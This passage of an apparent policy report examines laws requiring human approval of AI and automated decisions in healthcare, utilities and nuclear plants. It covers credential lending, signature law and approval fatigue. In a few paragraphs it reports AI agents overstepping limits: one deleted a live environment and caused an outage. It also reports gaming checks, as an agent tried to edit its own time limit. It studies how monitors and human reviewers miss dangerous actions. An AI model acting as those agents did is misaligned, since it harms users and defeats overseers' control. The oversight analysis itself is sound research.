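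The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their remaining claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not been used on them. The surviving claims allege that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. The unfair competition claim relies on the physician rule. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) emphasised that Cigna's own terms had called for a human doctor's evaluation.

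A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Two plaintiffs remain, and only one still has a claim that relies on the physician rule. Later that month, the parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case may proceed as a class action (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

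A legislature could ban batch approval for named decisions, such as raising the maximum pressure in a gas main. The airline dispatch rule is similar, because it requires a separate release for each flight. But even under a ban, software can show 50 plans one after another with the cursor already on "approve", so a person can still sign them all with little review. A ban can also make review harder. If 40 valve changes make sense only as a set, an engineer will understand them better together.

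A **cap on approvals per hour** would directly limit how fast people approve decisions. No infrastructure law appears to have one, but American law sets a similar limit for medical laboratories. After reports in the 1980s that overworked technicians were missing cancers on cervical smears, Congress passed a law under which a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on that many, or nearly five minutes per slide. Under the regulation, laboratories are not to use the maximum as a performance target.

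A cap on approvals would be harder to write for an AI system, which could bundle ten actions into one "plan" that needs only one approval. The law would have to count actions instead, or weight them by the harm they could do. An approver can also comply with a cap by waiting between approvals, without reviewing each decision more carefully.

### Standing approval: when small permissions add up

Standing approval can still involve judgment. An engineer who decides that a valve must close above a fixed pressure may think harder about that rule than about any single closure. Reactor operators give a similar kind of approval when they switch the feedwater pumps to automatic.

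Automating approvals is risky when a rule permits more than the approver realises. Suppose the gas engineer lets the AI system raise the pressure by up to 2% at a time. Each rise looks harmless, but 20 in a row would raise the pressure by 49%. The engineer should also have limited the total rise.

Step-by-step approval can fail in the same way. Tech Policy Press describes an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions through software tools) that deleted and recreated a live computing environment to fix a specific problem, causing a 13-hour outage. The article warns that a record could show 47 approvals from the user without showing what the approved actions would do together. A law that requires approval of "each action" should therefore also make somebody responsible for the combined result.

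A limit also has to be one that the AI system cannot change. The company Sakana AI tested an agent that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) recounts that when experiments ran too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. For a gas network, a suitable safeguard is a mechanical relief valve, or a lock that the AI system cannot alter.

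SB 833 would have let agencies drop prior approval without setting any limits if review was "substantially disruptive", which is looser than a standing approval. A better law could require each standing approval to state its limits and expire after a few months. Expiry dates can also become a formality if an engineer renews 60 rules every January with one signature.

### Software approval: what users of AI agents do

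The best recent figures on how people approve an AI agent's actions come from programming. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before running many of these commands.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users have also been turning the requests off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without a request. 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used the mode that bypasses permissions, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

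In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate AI check examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described a mode in which Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". A law requiring a human to approve each action would forbid this kind of software approval.

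Such a law might protect people less well. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the AI check.

| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
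| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the AI check caught 89%. If both had needed to approve a command before it could run, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the AI check alone. Their misses were not independent. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the AI check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check would have been most useful.

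The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so a utility's engineers would probably do better on their own network. The effect of fatigue is harder to dismiss. The testers refused about 17% of requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An approver in a control room might see that many in a quarter of a shift.

Data from real use show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

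The result weakens the case for sign-off laws that aim to catch errors. It matters less for laws that aim to keep machines from acting alone, because even an accurate AI check cannot serve that purpose. A utility could use both, with software blocking obvious dangers and a person deciding the few actions that could do great harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure", meaning live computer systems, and the same advice seems sensible for a gas network.

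### Do approvals wear out the approver?

Fatigue within a session may be only part of the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the work of overseeing AI agents gradually damages the abilities it requires.

Their argument starts with workload. An agent's user has a job to do and must also judge the agent's steps, which arrive faster than anyone can study them. The user tires of the requests, approves them by habit and, like the Polish endoscopy doctors, may lose skills without practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine improves.

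The last step is specific to AI, because developers often train and evaluate systems on signs of human approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of oversight worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible but do not document a case of it. The evidence that people approve out of habit is much stronger.

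One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. There is also some evidence that people adapt by removing the approval step, as many Claude Code users did when they switched off its permission requests.

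Another objection is that better-behaved AI systems will make human oversight unnecessary. The paper responds that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws already require oversight. This is a good reason to fix oversight now, but it doesn't show that people will always be needed. If an AI check keeps catching six times as many dangerous commands as people do, the case for human approval will have to depend more on responsibility and control than on catching errors.

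Passi and Singh put more of the blame on the companies that build and deploy agents. (Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not independent.) They conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that an overseer needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. Builders tend to provide a way to intervene and neglect the other three, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

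The record of how an AI system reached a decision can be hard to review. In one example, researchers asked a team of five AI agents which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking how they got their answer would have had to read 7,230 words. An AI system that reroutes power across a region could leave a much longer record, and the operator might have four minutes to review it.

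### Approving the plan instead of every step

If people can't read every step, perhaps they should approve whole plans instead. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, so the user can disagree with the aim. Users are also asked to approve plans less often, and at a point when changing course is easy.

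The comparison does not prove that people catch more dangers in plans, since users may reject a plan only because they want a different design. But they must have read enough of it to object.

Passi and Singh support setting goals and limits in advance, which they call steering, but do not think it is enough, because the person has to foresee what might go wrong and the agent may depart from its plan. In the laboratory they observed, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average the speeds of all the flies but used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the automatic check, and someone who approved the plan and looked at the result would have found nothing wrong.

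Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers mistook an agent's plan for a faithful guide to what it would do. A sign-off law that accepts approval of a plan should therefore make the approval lapse when the system departs from the plan. For the gas main, the engineer could approve the winter plan and a maximum pressure, which a physical device could enforce. The system would need further approval before any step it couldn't undo. That would take perhaps a dozen approvals in a season, few enough for the engineer to study each one.

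### Checking the approver

An employer or regulator could check whether people are reviewing plans properly by auditing approval times and refusal rates, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. An approver may have stopped reading the plans if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if reviews take no longer when the plans become more complex.

Such records can expose reviews as short as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, but Cigna already had them. It sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled, so it was measuring their speed and apparently saw no problem with it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could turn monitoring into surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. If approvers know that the auditor looks for reviews under two minutes, they will wait two minutes, and if they need a few refusals, they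 will refuse some harmless plans.

Even when approvers make an honest effort, their activity and confidence can mislead an auditor about whether they are really overseeing the AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely.

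Rechecking some of the decisions is more reliable. American rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that technicians have called normal. A utility could likewise have a second engineer review a random sample of approved plans without seeing the first engineer's conclusion. This too becomes a formality if the second engineer works for the same manager and knows that the sample always passes. Little is known about how well any of these audits would work with AI agents, because research on oversight has mostly used artificial tasks or stayed conceptual, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

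**Penalties on the employer** address the cause more directly, because the employer decides how many approvals each person has to get through. The foreclosure settlement penalized employers on a large scale, but only after years of false affidavits. To deter a company, a penalty has to exceed what the company saves by enough to make up for the chance that nobody finds out.

Cigna's documents show how large a penalty for wrongful denials might need to be. The company expected to save about $2.4 million a year by adding one nerve test to the PxDx list and denying 17,800 more claims, or roughly $135 per denial. If wrongful denials came to light only when patients appealed, and 5% of patients did, a $1,000 penalty would cost the insurer an average of $50 per wrongful denial, less than it saves. The penalty would have to exceed about $2,700 to outweigh the savings.

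An employer can also try to shift the blame to its engineers. It might write a policy that forbids approving plans unread, have every engineer sign it, and leave the workload as it was. A legislature could counter this by making an excessive workload an offence, so that a company that assigned one engineer 300 plans a day would break the law even if every plan turned out to be safe.

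## What happens when someone else uses the approver's credentials?

Someone other than the approver can get hold of their seal, password or access card. Suppose the gas company's engineer goes on holiday and leaves a password with a colleague, who lets the AI system use it so that work can continue. The company's records would show that a licensed engineer approved forty pressure plans that week, when the engineer had seen none of them.

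### Four separate facts

A sign-off law depends on four facts about each approval:

- **Validity:** the credential was genuine and in force, and so was the licence behind it.
- **Use:** the person it belongs to used it.
- **Sight:** that person saw the decision that then took effect.
- **Judgment:** that person considered the decision and concluded that it was acceptable.

Common credentials differ in how many of these they can prove.

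| | Validity | Use | Sight | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Password** | Shows that the account was active | Weak evidence, since anyone who knows it can enter it | None | None |
| **Hardware key** | Shows that the key was genuine and active | Shows that the key was present, but not who held it | None, unless the key has its own screen | None |
| **Biometric check** | Depends on whose data the company enrolled | Strong evidence that the enrolled person was present | None | None |
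| **Engineer's seal** | Names a licence that anyone can look up | Weak evidence, since anyone can press a stamp | Only the engineer's word | Only the engineer's word |

A hardware key is a small device that holds a secret number and uses it to sign electronic records. Anyone can check the signature without learning the secret, and the check fails if someone has since altered the record. The signature is better evidence than an ink stamp on a drawing, but a colleague who borrows the device and knows any PIN it needs can sign with it just as well.

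A credential can also keep working after the approver's certification expires. If a grid operator's certificate expires on Friday, their password will still work on Monday unless the company's software checks the register of certificates.

No credential can prove that the approver exercised judgment. An engineer's seal comes closest, because under the responsible charge requirement a seal is supposed to mean that the engineer controlled the work, but the drawing looks the same whether or not that is true.

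### Renting out a certificate

"Plan stamping" is American engineers' term for sealing work that one neither did nor supervised. Florida's engineering statute forbids it, and separately forbids engineers to let anyone else apply their seal to such work. The state's board can revoke the engineer's licence and fine them up to $5,000 per count. State boards deal with these cases one at a time, and nobody appears to have published a national total, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

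Engineers in China sometimes rent their certificates to companies where they do not work, so that the companies appear to have the qualified staff they need. In November 2018, China's Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development (2018) and six other government bodies issued a notice ordering a national campaign against this in construction, covering design engineers, architects, site managers and others. Engineers and companies had until the end of January 2019 to correct their registrations, and officials could choose not to punish those who did. After that, engineers caught renting out a certificate would lose their registration and could not apply again for three years. Companies that used rented certificates would go on a public blacklist, and recruitment agencies that arranged the deals could lose their licences.

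The notice gives no estimate of how many engineers were involved, but Dialogue Earth cites a figure for a related profession. An investigation by the newspaper *Southern Weekend* suggested that 16% of the engineers who prepare environmental impact assessments might be falsely registered. At one firm, some of the registered engineers could not name the street the office was on, and their office computers did not work when auditors tried to turn them on.

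Officials looked for rented certificates by comparing the company on each engineer's registration with the company that paid the engineer's social insurance. This check is easy to do, but it also flags engineers who haven't rented out their certificates. In 2019 the ministry had to list six situations in which a mismatch would not normally count as renting, such as when the engineer was retired or was a university lecturer working for the university's design firm.

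The practice continued after the campaign, and in 2024 the national government ordered another one. The Fujian Department of Housing and Urban-Rural Development (2024) planned to check housing-fund payments as well as social insurance. A company that borrows a certificate can pay those contributions too, so some officials now look for signs that the engineer was at work. A plan from the Huzhou city government (2025) treats attendance records that clearly contradict the project's logs as evidence of certificate renting. It also singles out projects for checks if key staff joined the winning company's insurance within three months before bidding closed.

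These checks can show that an engineer was employed by the right company and turned up for work, but not whether the engineer looked at the plans.

### Borrowed access at nuclear plants

In 2014 South Korea's energy ministry found that staff at two nuclear power stations had shared their logins with subcontractors. TriplePundit's *Security breaches threaten South Korea's nuclear power stations* puts the number of staff at 19 and reports that the subcontractors used the logins to approve their own jobs disposing of radioactive waste. If that is right, the sign-off rule failed completely, because the people who wanted to do the work also approved it. The article does not mention any harm from the jobs. It is a contributed article, but Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial *Reactor operator a disaster* confirms that staff at the Hanbit and Gori plants shared their passwords.

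The company that ran the plants did not know about the credential sharing until journalists reported it. The country's intelligence service had given the company its top security score that year and the year before. The company's records would have shown valid accounts approving ordinary jobs, just as they would have if nobody had shared credentials.

*Root Cause Analysis and Improvement Measures* (2021), by the plant's owner TEPCO, describes how a control-room worker at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant took a colleague's identity card without permission in September 2020 and used it to enter the main control room. Guards sensed that something was wrong but let him in. A biometric check also failed to stop him because a guard allowed his own data to be recorded on the colleague's card, so the machine correctly found that he matched it. A biometric check can therefore be no more reliable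 than the process for deciding whose data to enrol.

The plant discovered the misuse the next day, when the card's owner came to work and failed the check. This happened only because the worker had taken the card rather than borrowed it. In Korea, the owners had given their passwords away and had no reason to complain, so lending is much harder to discover than theft.

TEPCO's *Disciplinary Action* (2021) announced that the company had disciplined several people, including its president. In April 2021 the nuclear regulator effectively barred the plant from restarting, but the misuse of the card was a small part of the reason. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the regulator had also found the plant open to security breaches at 15 locations, 10 of which had gone without attention for more than a month.

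### Why people lend

The Korean staff were supposed to escort the subcontractors, but according to the JoongAng editorial, they did not want to be bothered with opening doors and files on the night shift. Sharing a password saved both sides time, and presumably caused no harm the first time they did it.

Money is a stronger motive for sharing credentials when a law makes certificates scarce. Chinese firms that wrote environmental assessments once had to have a certain number of licensed engineers on staff, according to Caixin Global's *Perverse Incentives Plague Environmental Impact Reporting in China* (2021). A firm with too few could hire another engineer at full salary or rent an engineer's name for less. If inspectors checked only the certificates on file, they could not have told the difference.

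China then stopped licensing the firms, which removed the staffing rule but left the engineers' own licences in place. The number of firms grew from 921 at the end of 2018 to more than 6,000 by October 2020. Firms no longer had to rent certificates to meet a quota, but far more of them now had a use for a licensed engineer's name. The 2018 construction notice was more selective. It told local authorities to abolish any certificate requirement that had no basis in law.

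The grid standard on certified operators could create a similar temptation, because a company's own work schedule would show when no certified operator was on duty. If the only certified person calls in sick, a shift manager may see a borrowed login as the safer choice.

### How much control of a signature does the law require?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has detailed rules on this for the electronic records that drug, food and medical-device companies have to keep. The rules do not cover utilities, but someone drafting a sign-off law could borrow from them. eCFR's *General requirements*, part of the rules known as Part 11, requires each electronic signature to be "unique to one individual" and forbids reusing it or reassigning it to another person, so a company could not create a signature called "duty engineer" and pass it from shift to shift.

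eCFR's *Electronic signature components and controls* requires a signature that does not use biometrics to have at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. A person who signs several records in one continuous session must use all the components for the first, but needs only one for the rest, provided that only that person can use it. This compromise between security and convenience means that, after the first signature, someone else at the approver's keyboard may need only a password to sign as the approver.

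Another section of Part 11, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires a link between each signature and its record, so that nobody can move the signature to another record "by ordinary means". The signed record must also include the signature's meaning, such as approval or authorship. An engineer who checked only the arithmetic in a pressure plan could then sign for the arithmetic alone.

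Part 11 also requires companies to run their systems so that using someone else's signature would take at least two people working together. This is a good defence against a thief acting alone, but a much weaker one against an approver who lends their credentials, because the approver and the borrower are already two people cooperating.

The EU's eIDAS regulation covers electronic signatures generally. An "advanced" signature must be made with a signing key that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use under their "sole control", and any later change to the document must be detectable. A "qualified" signature must also use a certified device and a certificate from an approved provider. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

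Under eIDAS, only a human being can make an electronic signature. A company uses an electronic seal instead. The regulation requires the seal's key to be under the company's "control" but not its "sole control", since many employees may have to use the seal. If an AI system sealed a plan with the company's key, the seal would show only that the plan came from the company, so a sign-off law that accepted such seals would no longer require a named approver.

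If the AI system could use the engineer's personal key whenever it liked, the engineer would probably not have sole control. Sole control is harder to judge if the engineer unlocks the key each morning and lets the system sign whatever falls within a standing approval. The regulation does not require a separate human act for every document, so a company could argue that the engineer kept control by deciding when to unlock the key. It would be harder to argue that the engineer saw what the system signed. A qualified signing device must not prevent the signer from seeing a document before it is signed, but the signer is not required to look at it.

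American grid rules allow shared accounts. At the facilities they cover, NERC's security standards require companies to identify who may use each shared account and to change the password, normally within 30 days, after someone who knows it leaves. The standards generally require more than a password for remote access. There is good reason to allow shared accounts, because control desks operate around the clock and some older equipment allows only one login. An operator who has to log in again during an emergency may also lose critical time.

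A command from a shared account can be traced only to the group of people who know the password. If five people know it and the roster puts two of them on shift, an investigator can narrow the search to those two, assuming nobody else has learned the password. That may be enough for a security investigation, but enforcing a sign-off law requires establishing which of the two approved the command, and whether either did.

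### Can software sign for a person?

American law on electronic transactions makes it easy for software to bind people to contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was "the act of the person". Anyone can prove this "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure works well. The official comments treat a program as the person's tool, so the program's actions can count as the person's own.

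The model law calls such a program an "electronic agent", a term much older than today's AI agents. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed its terms. The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute from 2000, similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. If a water company's software orders a tank of chlorine, the company can't refuse to pay on the grounds that no employee read the order.

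A company might try to extend this to sign-off by arguing that the law requires an operator's signature, that a signature can be electronic, and that the operator adopted the software's signature as their own. If the law required only that an operator "sign" each decision, this argument would have some force.

There are two good answers to this. The transactions laws cover dealings between two or more people or organisations, and an operator's approval of a chlorine dose inside one plant is not obviously one. More importantly, E-SIGN removes objections to a signature's electronic form but leaves other legal duties in place. If a law requires an operator to review and approve a decision personally, an electronic signature may meet the signature requirement, but the operator must still review the decision. Contract rules determine who is bound by an act, but a sign-off law must also determine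 who made the decision. A legislature could avoid the dispute by barring electronic agents from giving the approval.

Better credentials make it harder for an operator to deny an approval that someone else gave, because the company can point to a strong security procedure as proof of who signed. An operator whose password was on a note beside the screen can plausibly say that someone else used it, but one whose manager borrowed their hardware key may not be believed.

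### An AI agent in the operator's session

Suppose a certified operator at a water plant logs in to the control system for a night shift and starts an AI agent to help with routine work. The agent works inside the operator's session, so the control system treats its commands as the operator's. At 2:14 a.m. the log records that the operator's account raised the chlorine dose from 1.8 to 2.6 milligrams per litre.

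The operator may have decided on the change and typed it, or may have agreed to the agent's proposal, with or without reviewing it. The agent may also have acted alone while the operator was out checking a filter. In each case the log entry would be the same, showing that the account was active and when it issued the command, but not whether a person was at the desk.

Under federal guidelines from 1999, states should require certification for all operating staff who make process-control decisions affecting public health. At this plant, the regulator could find a certified operator on the roster, a valid login and a command within normal limits, but could not tell from the log whether the certified operator had made the decision.

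Other records might help. A door sensor could show that the operator left the room at 2:05, and the agent may keep a log of what it read and did. But the company or the supplier controls that log, and an agent with wide access to the operator's computer might be able to change it. Even a complete log would show only that the agent asked a question and received a "yes", which could have come from a passing colleague.

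Doubt about who changed a setting can last for years, even without AI, as it did at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. In February 2021 the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, rose to more than 100 times its normal level. An operator noticed and reversed it, and officials blamed an intruder. The plant's computers reportedly shared one password for remote access. Two years later, the city's former manager suggested that an employee had probably made the change by mistake, and the FBI said it had not been able to confirm an intrusion.

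### Separate identities for AI agents

The obvious fix for the log is to give the AI agent its own account. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on how to do this. The project would study how a computer system can distinguish agents from humans, limit what each agent may do, link it to the person it works for, and record its actions under its own name.

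One of the standards they are considering is OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that lists what the program may do and for how long. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI agents to other software, already uses OAuth. An extension to OAuth distinguishes impersonation, in which the token identifies only the person to the receiving system, from delegation, in which it names both the person and the program acting for them.

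With delegation, the log at the water plant could record that the agent changed the chlorine dose on the operator's behalf. An investigator would know whose permission the agent was using, and could revoke it without locking the operator out. The plant could also let the agent read the chlorine level but not change it, or let it change the level only within a narrow range.

But an agent can act "on behalf of" an operator who hasn't approved the specific action. The operator may have given the agent access at 7 p.m. and known nothing about the change at 2:14. Booth and colleagues list this among their open questions, asking how to "bind agent identity with human identity" when a human has to authorise an action, how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof, and how to trace its actions back to a human's authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny.

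A sign-off law could require separate identities for proposing and approving a change. The agent would submit the new chlorine dose under its own account, which could never approve anything, and the control system would wait for approval from the operator's credential. This works only if the agent has no access to that credential. In the example above, it had complete access because it was working inside the operator's session.

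NIST's project is at an early stage. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk by one of the paper's four authors. NIST now plans a laboratory demonstration, and the suggested uses are office work, computer security and software development. None involves controlling pumps or power lines, where older equipment may have no way to record two identities for one command. Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has separately asked for information on securing AI agents.

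### Making approvals harder to borrow

A law could require the approver to **authenticate again for each decision**. An agent in a logged-in session could then not approve anything by itself, and the log would link each approval to a particular moment. The time this takes depends on the number of approvals. If authentication takes 15 seconds, an approver with 200 proposals in a shift would spend 50 minutes on it, and would probably soon do it without thinking. A dozen decisions in a season would take three minutes in total. The requirement therefore suits a law that covers only a few dangerous actions better than one that covers every decision.

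To make credentials harder to share, a company could issue each approver a hardware key that works only with the holder's fingerprint. This would have prevented the password-sharing in Korea, at least in the form it took. It would not have been enough in Japan unless someone independent of the guards had controlled fingerprint enrolment. The Japanese plant has since stopped using registration equipment in the field and planned new rules for confirming identity.

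A plant also needs a way to approve an emergency action when the reader fails or the operator's hand is injured. Somebody could borrow this bypass like any other credential, so its use should trigger an immediate alert and a review the next day. People will use the bypass if it is quicker than the approved method.

A **display tied to what the approver signs** addresses the risk that the operator sees one action while the computer submits another. When an AI agent runs on the same computer as the approval screen, this may happen because of a fault or tampering. A separate device with its own small screen could show "raise chlorine dose to 2.6 mg/l until 6 a.m." and produce a signature valid only for that action. European banks already do something similar. EU rules require an online payer to see the amount and the payee, and the code that confirms the payment becomes invalid if either changes.

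This works well for payments because two facts describe the whole decision. A chlorine dose is nearly as simple. But a gas company's plan to replace a main might run to 60 pages, and a small screen could show only its title and a code that identifies the document. The signature would usefully prove which version the engineer approved, but the engineer would still have to read the plan on another screen and trust what it displayed.

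**Penalties for the lender and the employer** affect people's incentive to lend their credentials. Since November 2019, guidelines from China's Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development (2019) have called for heavier punishment of an engineer who is responsible for an accident and had also rented out a certificate. This is easy to justify but may not deter much lending, because few lenders expect an accident. The need for another campaign in 2024 suggests that a three-year ban did not deter everyone either, though nobody knows how much worse the problem would have been without it.

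The main difficulty is detection, since both sides gain from the arrangement and neither wants to report it. The Chinese grace periods gave people a chance to end such arrangements, and a legislature could go further by reducing the penalty for whichever side reports first. An operator who lent a password because a manager demanded it would then have some protection, and the manager would have to worry that the operator might report it.

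The employer should face the larger penalty. If a company has only one certified operator for a plant that runs all night, staff will almost inevitably borrow that operator's credentials, even if written policy forbids it. A law could require the company to name enough deputies, each with their own credential, and to stop or postpone any action that needs approval when none of them is available. For a small water company, that may mean sharing a certified operator with a neighbouring town. The operator would approve decisions remotely under their own name.

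## When do regulators let machines act without human approval?

Regulators let machines take many actions without human approval because some decisions can't wait for a person. An operator in the next town can approve a chlorine dose that can wait ten minutes, but some decisions on a power grid must be made in less than a second. A law that required human approval for every automatic action in infrastructure would ban equipment that protects people today. American nuclear rules have recently begun to let machines do more without approval.

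### Protective relays

A protective relay monitors the current and voltage on a power line and triggers a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. If a tree falls onto a high-voltage line and causes a short circuit, the current jumps to several times its normal level, which can wreck equipment and start a fire. Nearby generators can no longer send out all the power they produce, so they speed up, and within a few tenths of a second they may fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

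These are typical times for such a fault on the American grid:

| Event | Time after the fault |
|---|---|
| Relay detects the fault and signals the breaker | About 0.02 seconds |
| Breaker cuts off the current | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds |
| A person waiting for a warning light presses a button | About 0.25 seconds |
| Control-room screen shows new readings | Usually 2 to 4 seconds |
| Operator works out which line has failed and what to do | Tens of seconds at best |

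A sign-off rule would not work for protective relays, because a relay and breaker can detect and isolate a fault in less time than an operator would take to press an approval button, even without reading the request.

People make the decision about the line in advance, when an engineer calculates which readings indicate a fault and how long the relay should wait before it acts. This is a standing approval, and an unusually safe one, because the relay measures a few quantities, applies a fixed rule and can do only one thing. Another engineer can check the settings by playing recordings of past faults into the relay.

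Relays can still disconnect the wrong line. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio cut off a major line that had no fault, because heavy load and low voltage together matched its settings for a distant short circuit. The loss of that line set off a cascade that left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Human approval might have helped, since an overload develops more slowly than a short circuit. But the operators had already had about an hour to reduce the load after the first big line failed and had not done so, partly because they hadn't noticed that their alarm software had stopped working. Regulators later required relay settings that tolerate heavy loads, but did not require human approval before a relay disconnects a line.

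Universal sign-off would also need a lot of people. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays. A company with 100 small power plants and one approver at each would need at least 420 certified people. Those people would also make mistakes. In Anthropic's test with coding commands, an AI check blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as the human testers did.

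### Part 53: plants that need nobody to act

Under the NRC's conventional rules, in 10 CFR 50.54, only people whom the agency has individually licensed may operate a reactor's controls. Companies have had an alternative, Part 53, since 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. It covers reactors of any type, including those not cooled by water.

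The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026) divides Part 53 plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" is, broadly, a plant whose design limits the consequences of an accident even if nobody acts. For example, its chain reaction might slow as the fuel heats up, and natural airflow might carry away leftover heat. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", and its operators still need individual licences.

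At a self-reliant plant, "generally licensed" operators work the controls. The NRC does not license them individually, because a general licence covers everyone in a class who meets its conditions. This makes the qualification easier to get, but under § 53.740(c), in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), a plant owner may let only suitably licensed operators manipulate the controls. Paragraph (h) still requires sign-off for emergency departures from the plant's binding limits, though a generally licensed operator may now give it.

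Part 53 relaxes the rule for other equipment that can affect the reactor's power, such as feedwater pumps. At a conventional plant, a worker may use this equipment only with the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. At a Part 53 plant, a licensed person must be monitoring the plant at the time but need not consent. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator's role changes from constitutive to corrective.

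### Load following

The largest change concerns load following, in which a plant automatically adjusts its output in response to signals from outside, usually from the grid. Paragraph (f) of the same section permits this if at least one of three safeguards can immediately refuse a demand that could endanger the plant:

- an automatic protection system set to more cautious limits than usual
- an automated control system
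- a licensed operator

Part 53 requires only one safeguard, so a company can choose the automated control system and have no person able to refuse a request to change the plant's output. If an AI system at a grid control centre sent a signal to cut output, it could go straight to the reactor's control system, and output could fall without approval from anyone at the control centre or the plant.

The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a later proposal, notes that § 50.54 does not permit this kind of load following. This weakens the literal argument that software may move a conventional reactor's control rods freely because it is not "anyone". The NRC evidently thinks its older rules prohibit at least some automatic power changes, though a remark in a proposal is not a binding interpretation.

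Part 53 defines automation as "a device or system that accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task", which covers thermostats as well as AI systems. Paragraph (f) does not distinguish between a control system that applies fixed limits and one trained on data to decide which demands to refuse. The NRC would still examine either system when reviewing the plant's design.

### Part 57: reactors with nobody on site

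In May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. Microreactors produce from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts, and some would arrive in shipping containers.

*Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) lists two entry criteria for a reactor design. It may contain at most 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. Across a broad range of accidents, a person outside the plant's restricted area must receive no more than 1 rem of radiation, a little more than the average American receives from all sources in a year and a half. The design must also reduce the chain reaction when the power rises, and remove leftover heat without relying on active equipment.

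If nobody has to act to keep the dose below 1 rem, the plant is "operator-independent" and can use generally licensed operators. The company would train and examine them itself, under an NRC-approved examination programme, and send the agency their names each year. They would not need a medical examination.

| | Conventional plant | Part 53, self-reliant plant | Part 57, operator-independent plant (proposed) |
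|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may work the controls** | Individually licensed operators | Generally licensed operators | Generally licensed operators |
| **Load following** | Not permitted, according to the NRC | Permitted with an automatic or human safeguard | Permitted with an automatic or human safeguard |
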